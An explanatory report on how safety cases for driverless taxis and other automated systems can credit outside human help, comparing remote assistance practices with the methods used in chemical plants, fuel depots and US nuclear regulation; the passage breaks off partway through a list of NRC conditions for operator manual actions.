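# Crediting outside human intervention in safety cases for deployed AI systems

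## Safety cases and what it means to credit human help

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system into service, is responsible for the safety case. Safety cases predate driverless cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, to a British Ministry of Defence standard. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group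 said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report excerpted in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A safety case has to account for people as well as machines. When a driverless taxi gets into trouble, a remote employee, a recovery crew or a police officer often helps it out. External human intervention is any action that prevents or limits harm from an automated system and is taken by a person who is not part of that system. Whoever writes or judges the safety case has to decide which of these people the argument may rely on.

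### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for instance that a taxi service poses no unreasonable risk to anyone in or near its vehicles in a given city. The argument splits that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence such as test results, hazard analyses, service records, staffing rosters, and contracts.

Standards differ on how much a safety case's claim has to cover. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262, the general standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers harm from malfunctions and relies on evidence from the development process. Under UL 4600, the claim covers the whole system, and the test is whether the risk that remains after every mitigation is acceptable. The difference matters when a car stops exactly as its designers intended but blocks an ambulance, because someone may be harmed even though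 nothing has malfunctioned.

In both standards, risk combines the probability of a loss with its severity, and a measure reduces risk by lowering either one. Each measure enters the safety case as a smaller claim, such as "A recovery crew clears any stopped car within fifteen minutes." That claim holds only if a crew is on duty, learns of the stop, can get through the traffic, and knows how to move the car. Each of these conditions needs evidence beyond a statement that crews exist.

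### The removal test

To credit a measure is to count it as reducing risk in the safety case, so that the case would be weaker without it. A reader can test for this by removing the measure from the case, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the safety claim still holds. The deployer credited the measure if and only if the claim then fails, regardless of how useful the measure is in practice or whether the deployer acknowledges relying on it.

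Suppose, with invented numbers, a deployer claims that taxis standing in traffic lanes cause fewer than one injury crash in 10 million trips. One trip in 10,000 ends with a taxi standing in a lane, and each minute there carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury crash. If a recovery crew clears the taxi in ten minutes on average, the risk per trip is 1/10,000 × 10/20,000, or one crash in 20 million trips, and the claim holds. Without the crew, the taxis stand for an hour on average, and the risk rises sixfold to three crashes in 10 million trips. Because the claim holds only with the crew, the deployer has credited the crew. Passers-by who wave traffic around the taxi may lower the risk further, but the deployer has not credited them, because the claim holds without their help.

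Credit can also slip in unannounced. Say the ten-minute average comes from service records, and in a third of those stops a police officer moved the taxi before the crew arrived. Strike out the police and the average lengthens. Past twenty minutes the claim fails, although the word "police" appears nowhere in the argument. (The one-hour figure has the same defect, since somebody moved those taxis too.)

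Measures that back each other up should be removed together in the test. Suppose a remote operator and a crew could each clear every taxi in time. The claim would survive the loss of either one but not of both, so the deployer credited the pair. Removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the deployer credited neither.

The word "credit" has a settled meaning in American particle-accelerator laboratories. SLAC's *Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements* (2024) defines a credited control as one that a hazard analysis has formally designated as essential for protecting people or the environment from unacceptable risk. A "defense-in-depth control" adds protection beyond that. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Policy for Selection of Safety Related Credited Controls* (2021) quotes the US Department of Energy's phrase "essential for safe operation" and tells analysts to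 work out an accident's consequences assuming that any equipment that must act in response fails. The removal test applies the same assumption to people. It is stricter than the laboratories' definition in one respect, because a deployer cannot avoid crediting a measure by leaving it off the list of credited controls.

Both laboratories add a rule that if a credited control needs another system to work, the relevant part of that system counts as part of the control. For a remote operator, the control would then include the mobile network, the operations centre's power supply and the cameras on the vehicle.

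### A taxi stopped in a traffic lane

The running example is a driverless taxi that has stopped in a traffic lane on a busy city road with a passenger aboard. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, cannot continue the trip. The taxi's hazard lights are flashing, and other vehicles are pulling out to pass it. Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that any useful AI system with a physical body will sometimes get stuck, and must then wait in some safe way until a person resolves the problem.

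A fair number of people might do so:

- a remote assistant, who answers a request from the ADS
- a remote driver, if the deployer employs any and the taxi allows it
- the deployer's own recovery crew, who travel to the taxi and move it
- a towing firm, under contract or called out on the day
- gig workers, who accept small jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open
- the passenger, who can press the help button or get out
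- police officers and firefighters
- bystanders and other motorists, who may warn traffic or ring the company

Several of these come from Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. Koopman objects to sorting everyone into "driver" or "assistant" and looks instead at what each person does, on site or remotely.

The more useful division for a safety case is between controlled and uncontrolled resources. Controlled resources are people the deployer employs or has under enforceable contract, and the deployer sets their number, training, equipment and duty to respond. The remote staff and the recovery crew normally qualify. Uncontrolled resources are people who may help but have no obligation to the deployer, such as police, firefighters and bystanders. The passenger is also an uncontrolled resource, since a passenger has no duty to help.

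Some cases are borderline. A towing firm counts as controlled if its contract fixes response times and equipment, but not if the deployer merely has its phone number. A gig worker who is free to decline the job has no duty to respond, even if the job is paid. Training alone does not put responders under the deployer's control. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The training may help them move a Waymo more quickly, but the company still cannot dispatch them.

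### Why a minimal risk condition may still be dangerous

The taxi is in what engineers call a minimal risk condition (MRC), a name that sounds more reassuring than it should. An MRC is the stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers mean it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. If the system fails, or the taxi reaches the edge of its ODD, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to bring the vehicle to an MRC.

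The wording of the last definition changed in 2020. In January, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the entry mentioned only stopping to "reduce the risk of a crash". The second version is less strict, and a vehicle can meet it by stopping in a live lane. Draft United Nations guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, lists stopping in lane among the possible end states, along with the shoulder and the nearest parking spot.

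A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society distinguishes the *attainable* minimal risk condition (MRC), the best state that the automated driving system (ADS) can reach given its own faults, from the *expected* MRC, the state that a working ADS ought to reach in that vehicle on that road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected MRC. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the vehicle could still roll to the shoulder and only the ADS is unable to guide it there. Stopping in the lane is then the attainable MRC but falls short of the expected one. If "MRC" meant only the attainable condition, the claim that "the taxi always reaches an MRC" would be close to true by definition, and an assessor would learn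 almost nothing about risk from it.

How dangerous the stop is depends largely on where it happens. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the MRC as only the least risky state in the situation, which may still be too risky to accept. A motorway lane is worse than a city street because passing traffic is much faster, and even a hard shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes. Moving the vehicle again is also risky. The remote connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to pull away. They conclude that the operator sometimes has only unacceptable options. Their evidence comes from a structured exercise with experts on private cars and includes no crash data, so it shows that these situations can arise but not how often.

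Stopping can do harm before the wait for human help begins. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They judged the manoeuvre unsafe under that study's assumptions. Stopping can also endanger people far from the vehicle. Koopman and Widen point to stopped robotaxis that hold up fire engines, which may put someone in a burning building several streets away at risk.

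Reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC) rarely completes the safety argument. It lowers a taxi's risk per minute, but the total risk keeps growing until somebody moves the taxi.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The first person to learn of the stop will usually be working remotely. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives advice or makes decisions at the system's request, while the system keeps control of the vehicle's motion. The assistant might confirm that a lane is clear or suggest a path around an obstacle. In remote driving, a person at a distance controls the motion in real time, often with a steering wheel and pedals. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, found the same words used for different tasks and different words used for the same task, so anyone reading a safety case should check what the remote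 staff can do.

Waymo's *Advice not control* describes a service of the first kind. Its staff respond to specific requests, the ADS may use or reject their advice, and nobody watches the vehicles continuously. If the ADS does not detect a problem, it sends no request, however alert the staff are. A deployer can therefore credit remote assistance with reducing the risk only from problems that the vehicle detects or someone else reports.

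Koopman rejects the further claim, made by some in the industry, that assistants have no safety role because the ADS does the driving. His argument is hard to fault. An assistant's wrong answer can cause a crash if it changes what the vehicle does, and there is no point in requesting an answer that changes nothing. The French transport ministry takes a similar line in DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding methodological paper. It holds that the safety demonstration should include remote intervention where a system relies on it to operate safely.

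Remote driving gives the operator more power to clear the lane but makes the radio link more critical. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. In their example, a remote operator guides a vehicle through roadworks outside its ODD. If the link degrades there, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS may be unable to perform a proper MRM because it is already outside the conditions it was built for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop without help. This addresses the lost connection, but the stopped vehicle must still wait for someone to come.

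### Help that usually comes

Outside help often comes, but nobody can guarantee it. San Francisco's head of emergency management testified at the March hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for stopped Waymos, a role Waymo says it does not want them to have. When more than 100 robotaxis halted at once in Wuhan in spring 2026, one passenger saw a screen message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

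Help may also be unavailable when it matters most. In a common-cause failure, one event both creates the need for help and disables the help. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that were stranded after a concert crowd reportedly overloaded the mobile network, and ask what an earthquake would do. It could knock out the traffic lights, cut the link to the remote staff, block the roads that recovery crews use and occupy every police officer in the city, all within the same minute. Average response times from ordinary weeks are a poor guide to how quickly help would arrive in such an event.

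Under the strict answer to this problem, a deployer may credit only controlled resources, so the safety claim must hold even if no police officer, firefighter or bystander helps. Under the looser answer, a deployer may also credit uncontrolled help to the extent that evidence shows it arrives in time and works, but must reduce the credit to account for the times it will not.

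## Listing the people a deployment depends on

Under both the strict and the loose answer, the deployer first needs a list of the people who might help, because nobody can apply the removal test to someone, such as a police officer, who is missing from it.

Job titles are a poor basis for this list. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies what their remote staff do, and the replies describe rather different jobs under similar names. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its "remote assistance specialists" give only information and advice. Tesla says its "remote assistance operators" may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. A list of job titles also leaves out everyone who is not on the payroll.

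### Six roles, on site and remote

Koopman starts from the work instead, and sorts it into six roles. A person can fill each of them on site or remotely.

| Role | On site | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | A driver at the wheel steers the taxi | A remote driver steers it from a desk with a wheel and pedals |
| Supervise | A safety driver watches the automation and brakes if it errs | An employee watches the taxi continuously, with a stop button to hand |
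| Decide | Someone in the car confirms a lane change | An assistant answers whether a traffic light is red |
| Respond | A crew travels to a stuck taxi and moves it | An employee works out how to free the taxi, or talks to the police |
| Stand by | A mobile crew waits for a call | A pool of operators waits for the next request |
| Maintain | Technicians inspect, charge and repair the taxi | A technician reads a fault warning and decides whether the trip should end |

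A supervisor must notice a problem and step in without being prompted, while a decider can wait for a request from the system. If people only answer requests, describing them in a safety case as "monitoring the fleet" credits the deployment with a safeguard it does not have.

Deciding gradually becomes responding as the question becomes more open-ended. "Is that light red?" has a fixed set of answers, while "What do I do now?" may call for a plan, a phone call to the police or a check for someone trapped under the car. The same employee may do both within a minute, but they require different skills, so the list should have a row for each.

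People on standby are easy to leave off the list because nothing happens while they wait, but they have to be awake, sober and free to act within a set time. Maintenance workers are easy to leave off because they do their work before the trouble starts. A technician who leaves a camera dirty makes the remote assistant less able to help when someone asks hours later.

Koopman's scheme does not distinguish people the deployer controls from people it doesn't. A police officer who moves a taxi and a company crew that moves it are both responding on site, but the deployer controls only the crew. The list therefore needs separate columns for role and employer.

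Going through tasks after roles may identify people whom the list of roles misses. The French Ministry for Transportation lists functions such as changing a route, opening doors, reassuring passengers, talking to first responders and restoring a lost connection. Some of these fall outside the French legal definition of remote intervention, but the ministry still wants the safety demonstration to cover them if they affect safety. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation that visited operations centres, treats remote assistance as only one of a centre's seven elements.

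### What to record about each person

For each person the list should record who notices the problem, who employs the person, what duty they owe, what they can see and what they may do. Here is how it might look for the taxi stopped in a traffic lane, with an invented deployer:

| Person and role | Who notices | Employer | Duty | Can see | May do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant (decide) | The ADS, which sends a request | Contractor | Answer requests during the shift | Exterior cameras | Suggest a path, or hand over |
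| Incident responder (respond, remote) | The assistant, or a caller | Deployer | Take over stops the assistant cannot clear | Exterior and cabin cameras, fault log | Send a crew, unlock doors, call emergency services |
| Recovery crew (stand by, respond) | The incident responder | Deployer | Clear the taxi within fifteen minutes | The whole scene, on arrival | Drive or tow the taxi away |
| Depot technician (maintain) | The technician, at inspection | Deployer | Inspect before each shift | The taxi, off the road | Keep it out of service |
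| Police officer (respond) | The officer, or a member of the public | City | None to the deployer | The whole scene | Direct traffic, and move the taxi if its controls allow |
| Passenger (respond) | The passenger | None | None | The cabin and the view outside | Press the help button, or get out |

The "who notices" column deserves the most attention. The crew waits for the incident responder, who usually waits for the assistant, who waits for the ADS. If the ADS does not detect that it is stuck, the only people in the table who would notice are the police officer and, if the taxi is occupied, the passenger. Neither has any obligation to the deployer, so even a deployer with a fully staffed operations centre may depend on strangers to prompt its own staff to act.

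The duty column should include working hours. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told Markey that most of its remote assistants work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an earlier shift starting at 7:45 a.m. A safety case can't rely on staff with these hours to help a taxi that stops at 10 p.m.

What people can see also varies more than you would expect from their job titles. Motional's remote agents can judge whether the next lane is clear because they have the exterior cameras and sensors. They have no cabin cameras or audio, so they can't tell whether the passenger has collapsed.

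### From a call for help to an action

A complete list does not show that help will work. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, sets out five steps, all of which have to succeed:

1. The system detects a situation it cannot handle and reduces the risk while it waits.
2. Its call for help gets through.
3. A person with the right skills is free.
4. That person comes to understand the scene.
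5. That person has the authority to act, or passes the problem to someone who has.

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives an example of human intervention failing at the first step. A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, misjudged the type of crash, and began to pull over with the person trapped underneath. It had alerted the operations centre but did not wait for a reply, so more staff or better training would not have helped.

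For the call itself, the companies mostly discuss delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the seven replies, lists average one-way delays between 100 and 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and treats the spread as a serious risk. It may well be one for remote driving, but a quarter of a second hardly matters for a taxi that is standing still. The concern there is a connection that fails altogether. Waymo explains in its letter of 17 February 2026 that its cars can drive on without a connection and find a place to pull over, but this does not help a car that has stopped because it cannot move.

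Companies mostly don't publish the numbers that determine whether anyone suitable is free. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, since most sessions last seconds. But the 70 include Waymo's Event Response Team, the senior staff who handle collisions, the police and towing. That whole team works in the United States, where only about half of the assistants are based, so probably no more than 35 people on duty could manage a crash, and perhaps far fewer. A list that gives one total for "remote staff" would hide this. Zoox has a sensible safeguard for busy periods. It tracks how occupied its remote staff are, and its letter describes calling in more of them, moving sessions to another centre or reducing the number of taxis available.

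A remote employee needs time to understand the scene, and part of it may be out of view. Koopman gives the example of a person under a car that has no good sensors underneath. A crash can also disable the cameras the employee relies on.

Authority is the easiest step to overlook because it depends on company rules as much as on equipment. Waymo has a tool that prompts a car stopped in a lane of a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Only specially trained members of the Event Response Team may use it, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. An assistant in the Philippines who sees a car stopped in such a lane would have to pass the case to someone on that team, who would need to be free and to take in the scene from the beginning.

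Koopman wrote the five steps for remote help, but they also apply to people on the street. Police officers see the scene directly and don't need a call from the ADS. They usually have difficulty at the last step, because they have legal authority over the taxi but no practical way to move it.

### A hazard study of a driverless fleet

In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, searched for such failures across a hypothetical ride-hailing fleet of 100 to 300 cars without safety drivers. They modelled three decision-makers: the vehicle, an operations centre and a maintenance centre. The remote staff in their model watch the cars continuously and can send commands, but cannot steer.

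They used four methods in combination:

- Event sequence diagrams follow a trip through a series of yes-or-no questions to its possible endings. Did the car respond properly to the problem? If not, did the remote operator notice in time? Four diagrams produced 41 outcomes.
- Concurrent task analysis breaks each decision-maker's goals into the tasks needed to reach them, and yielded more than 200 tasks.
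- Fault trees work backwards from a failure to its causes. The researchers built them for 13 events.
- System-theoretic process analysis maps the commands and feedback that pass between the parts, and asks which could be unsafe even if nothing has broken. It covered 38 commands and 35 kinds of feedback.

The search produced 43 high-level hazards with 912 ways for them to arise. The report presents twenty hazard scenarios that concern remote operations. In fourteen, the operations centre does not notice that a car needs to stop, sends the wrong command, loses touch with the passenger or does not call first responders. In five, the vehicle fails, for example by not asking for help after an incident. In the last, the maintenance centre does not send a recovery team. The researchers gave ten of the twenty their highest risk rating, based on frequency, severity and controllability.

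One of the endings is the running example, in which a car reaches its minimal risk condition and the centre does not start recovery. The researchers call this car "stranded" and rate the outcome as medium severity. That seems low for a car standing in fast traffic, but they did not break the consequences down by speed or location.

The tracing of causes is more useful than the ratings for building a list. In one scenario, the centre fails to notice that a car with passengers needs to stop. The operator may have missed a collision or an emergency-stop request. The car may also have sent an incomplete status report or failed to detect that its connection was lost, and either fault may have occurred because a technician skipped an update. A single row marked "remote operator" would cover only some of these causes.

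The researchers then derived 140 protective measures, 63 of them for remote operations, and worked out who should be responsible for them. The fleet operator can set shift lengths and staffing levels and train its staff without outside help, but it needs the ADS developer's cooperation for incident procedures and for the controls that let staff intervene. The researchers also advise fleet operators to consider restricting service to areas with reliable connections, even where the ADS could drive safely without a connection.

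Their way of ranking the measures contains a warning about budgets. They multiplied four scores:

priority score = safety impact × cost × time × frequency

A low score means high priority. Safety impact runs from 1 (very high) to 5, and the other three ratings run from 1 (least demanding) to 3. A measure with the greatest safety impact that is also expensive, slow and never finished scores 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which puts it in the lowest class. A well-designed screen and alarm system for remote operators ended up there, although the operators cannot do without one. The researchers therefore overrode the formula and gave top safety priority to every measure with a high or very high safety impact.

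The study has limits as a template. It relies on expert judgement about an imaginary fleet, so it can suggest where to look but not how often anything happens. It treats first responders mainly as people the centre calls, and does not model what they do on arrival. Most importantly, its remote staff are supervisors in Koopman's sense, while Waymo's only answer requests. A service like Waymo's therefore still has the hazard but has no remote supervisor to catch it. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, have since used a similar approach to derive measures of how safely safety drivers and remote operators work with heavy vehicles.

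### Do remote assistants have a safety role?

Much of the industry would object to listing remote assistants at all. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), a group of companies developing the technology, describes remote assistance in its best practice as a way to improve the fleet's performance and use. According to a sentence that Koopman quotes, remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT", the dynamic driving task of steering, braking and watching the road. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains that assistants are not supposed to notice danger and intervene, so their work keeps trips going but does not keep them safe. Koopman called the document useful and timely in an interview for that article, but has since become a critic of the industry's position.

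In its letter to Markey, Waymo took the same position as the consortium. It repeated that the ADS may reject advice and added that, in the vast majority of cases, the ADS resolves the issue before anyone answers its request. But the same letter calls these requests "a helpful safety redundancy", and Tesla wrote that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". The definition of remote assistance from the standards body BSI (2023) is also inconsistent, because it excludes safety-critical interventions but lists safety among the things that remote assistance supports.

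Koopman argues that an answer which changes what the vehicle does is a safety decision. For example, a remote assistant may be asked what colour a traffic light is, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, or whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He points out that answering the first two questions is part of the driving task, which assistants supposedly never perform. In January 2024, a Waymo went through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury.

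The claim that assistants have no safety role contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that no harm follows if the assistant fails to answer. Aurora argues this for its trucks, which it says would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That is plausible for a truck that can reach a safe place, but much less so for a taxi already stopped in a traffic lane, where every minute without an answer adds risk.

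The other is that no harm follows if the assistant answers wrongly, because the ADS would reject dangerous advice. This can hold when the car is able to check the advice with its own sensors. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had seen a cyclist about to enter it. But when a car asks what colour a light is, it does so because it could not tell from its sensors, so it has little to check the answer against. The car is therefore least able to reject wrong advice when it most needs a correct answer. Markey's office found that all seven companies claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. As a counterexample, it cited a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin after an assistant answered wrongly.

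None of this makes an assistant a remote driver, but the assistant's task is a safety task all the same.

The dispute is partly about blame. Koopman calls blaming the computer "accountability laundering", because a computer cannot answer to a court. He would hold the manufacturer accountable when its system accepts bad advice. He warns against blaming assistants alone, because the company could then scapegoat an employee for a badly designed service. The removal test still determines whether the deployer has credited the assistants, however the law assigns blame.

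### When the deployer denies the dependency

If a deployer says its assistants have no safety role, its safety case will contain no claim about them, and nobody will have to show that their answers are timely and correct. The deployer could also replace them without reopening the case. Koopman expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest staff that regulations allow, and eventually towards chatbots. Ma and colleagues put managing organisational change among the fleet operator's top priorities, but a deployer can hardly manage how changes to the assistants' job affect safety if it says the job has no bearing on safety.

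Remote assistants may be carefully trained and monitored even when a developer denies that their role is safety-critical. Waymo certifies assistants for each type of request, retrains them every six months, gives 45% of them a random drug and alcohol test each quarter, and logs every interaction. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme. AVSC (2026) has also issued a best practice on training remote assistants and on the human factors that affect their performance.

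There is no standard for judging whether all this is enough. TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's practice against the AVSC document, including whether the work counted as assistance and not remote driving, but that does not establish how often an assistant may misread a traffic light before the service becomes too dangerous. An assessor would need a claim such as "assistants misidentify a signal in fewer than one request in a million" (an invented figure) to judge the training against, and a deployer that denies depending on its assistants has no reason to make one. Outsiders cannot supply one either, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

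The list should therefore include the assistants, whatever the deployer's official position. For each type of request, it should also record what the vehicle does if no answer comes and what it does if the answer is wrong. The stopped taxi might stay in the lane until a crew arrives if it gets no answer, and a wrong answer might make it pull out in front of a passing car unless its own sensors detect the car in time. The deployer can test whether the sensors do so by giving the taxi bad advice on a closed track.

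## Tests applied to human action in chemical plants, nuclear power and aviation

Even a complete list of helpers does not establish which of them a safety case may credit. Older industries have had to decide this for control-room operators, plant workers and pilots. The chemical industry has come closest to a general method.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates the risk of one accident scenario to roughly the nearest factor of ten. Several companies developed their own versions in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, combined them in a textbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). According to CCPS, before LOPA the loudest or most persistent person in the room occasionally decided how many safeguards a plant needed.

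An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a worker letting too much petrol into a storage tank, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then looks for independent protection layers, which are safeguards that could each stop the accident alone. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. The numbers multiply:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

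Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker starts to overfill a tank once in ten years. An operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it overflows once in 1,000 years.

Safety assessments usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an industry guide from Petro Solutions, gives this figure on condition that the alarm shares no hardware with whatever caused the problem. Teaching slides from Purdue University add that the alarm must actively alert the operator, not just show a reading on a display. Someone with a procedure and training for that alarm must also always be at the post where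 it sounds, and must have about 20 minutes to respond before the hazard develops.

The credit allowed for human action is modest compared with what hardware can receive. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) allows a failure probability of 0.01 for a single pressure relief valve and 0.001 for a pair of full-size ones. Bridges and Dowell were among LOPA's originators.

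The 2017 conference paper *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* points out that a person, unlike an automatic trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting the plant down unnecessarily. However, *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) notes that people who have to respond to a problem almost always have other tasks to do. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes two further problems, nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which so many alarms sound together that the operator may miss the one that matters.

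### The conditions for a protection layer

In December 2005 about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), which brought together the fuel industry and its regulators, later published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which sets out how to apply layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to such tanks. The document requires every protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

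An effective layer must have ways to detect the danger, work out what to do and do it in time. It must also stop the accident without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm alone fails this condition because it cannot close a valve. The layer has to include the operator who hears the alarm, the instructions they follow and the valve or pump switch they use.

Independence is harder to judge when people are involved. PSLG compares two ways a tank can overfill. In the first, the automatic gauge sticks, and the operator filling the tank may still count as a protection layer, provided that a separate alarm warns of the high level. In the second, the gauge works but the operator fails to stop the flow. The analyst may have to exclude the same operator's response to the alarm, because whatever distracted the operator the first time could well do so again. Where a layer shares parts with the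 normal control system, PSLG allows it to be credited with reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten, and only if the analyst can show that it is independent enough.

Bridges and colleagues give the basic rule that an analyst may credit a work group, such as one operating shift, only once in a scenario. A second operator from the same shift therefore does not count as a second layer. People on the same shift share a supervisor, a room, a workload and often a mistaken idea of what is going on. If an analyst counted two of them at a failure probability of 0.1 each, the calculation would show a hundredfold reduction in risk, when the rule allows only a tenfold reduction.

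Software that reminds the operator when a tank is nearly full does not count separately either. PSLG treats it as part of the operator's reliability, because the same person still has to stop the flow. It also warns analysts to look for operators who rely on the reminder, since they may have stopped watching the level themselves.

A layer is auditable only if there is evidence that it still works as well as the analysis assumes. For equipment, this evidence comes from inspection and testing. For people, PSLG wants a defined standard of performance, emergency exercises, observed practical tests and records that somebody can check later. Training certificates would cover only part of this.

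Bridges and colleagues write that human action must be "validated and documented" to count as a protection layer, yet most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Many analysts take the failure probability from a published list and never check it at their own site. Bridges and colleagues also complain that the industry's 2015 guidebook lacks critical text on how to measure this probability for a human response, so even a conscientious company may not know how many drills would justify a failure probability of 0.1.

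In one example, companies did measure human error. Relief valves often have manual valves on the pipes beside them, which workers close for maintenance and sometimes forget to reopen. Several companies found that the relief valves themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. The chance that somebody had left a manual valve closed was about 1% to 4%, even when it was tagged as sealed open. The guidebook's committee therefore gave relief valves with such manual valves a failure probability of 10%. A site could claim a lower probability only after an independent audit showed an error rate below 0.5%, or after it installed something more reliable than a tag.

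### Why emergency response usually gets no credit

Analysts using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) normally give no credit for the plant's own emergency response, such as its fire brigade, or the community's, such as the evacuation of nearby streets. Both begin after the release that the other layers should have prevented. Their success depends on the wind, the traffic, the time of day and whether people hear and believe the warning, so a single failure probability is hard to defend. Evacuating the neighbourhood also doesn't protect workers close to the release.

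The Buncefield explosion showed that analysts could badly misjudge the time available. According to PSLG, they would probably have expected, at worst, a fire that killed one person on site, with evacuation protecting people off site. PSLG's later guidance assumes that everyone within 250 metres of the tank dies unless they are in a building designed to withstand such an explosion. Evacuation can save those people only if it finishes before the vapour ignites.

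The exclusion is not absolute, since PSLG includes evacuation among the layers an analyst might consider. But it warns against using a single number for a factor that differs from one exposed person to another. An office worker 200 metres away may have time to leave when a worker at the tank does not. The analyst should then divide the people at risk into groups and work out the harm to each. Emergency response still matters when it is left out of the calculation, and CCPS's textbook has a section on using LOPA to plan it.

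### Manual actions after a nuclear plant fire

American nuclear regulators took up the question after finding that plants already relied on people in ways nobody had approved. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. From 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required older plants to protect such cables where they shared a fire area. A plant could use a three-hour fire barrier. Alternatively, it could combine fire detectors and automatic suppression with either a one-hour barrier or a gap of more than 20 feet containing nothing flammable.

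In the early 1990s the NRC found that Thermo-Lag, a widely used fire barrier material, would not last as long as required. Inspectors later discovered that some plants, instead of upgrading it or providing the required separation, relied on workers to go into the plant during a fire and operate valves or breakers by hand. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that such unapproved actions broke the rule. An industry representative replied that the actions were widespread and had been common even before the trouble with Thermo-Lag.

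The NRC accepted that some of these actions might be safe enough. It began writing conditions for them into its regulations, but dropped the plan after concluding that the change would not much reduce the number of exemption requests. It instead published the conditions as guidance for its reviewers in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007). Meeting these conditions is not enough to comply with the fire rules, which also call for other protection such as detection and automatic suppression.

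Under the NRC's guidance, an action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. In the NRC's example, a crew succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

A plant has to show several things about each action:

- **Information.** Instruments tell the operators that they need to act, help them choose the right action and confirm that it worked. The fire must not disable those instruments.
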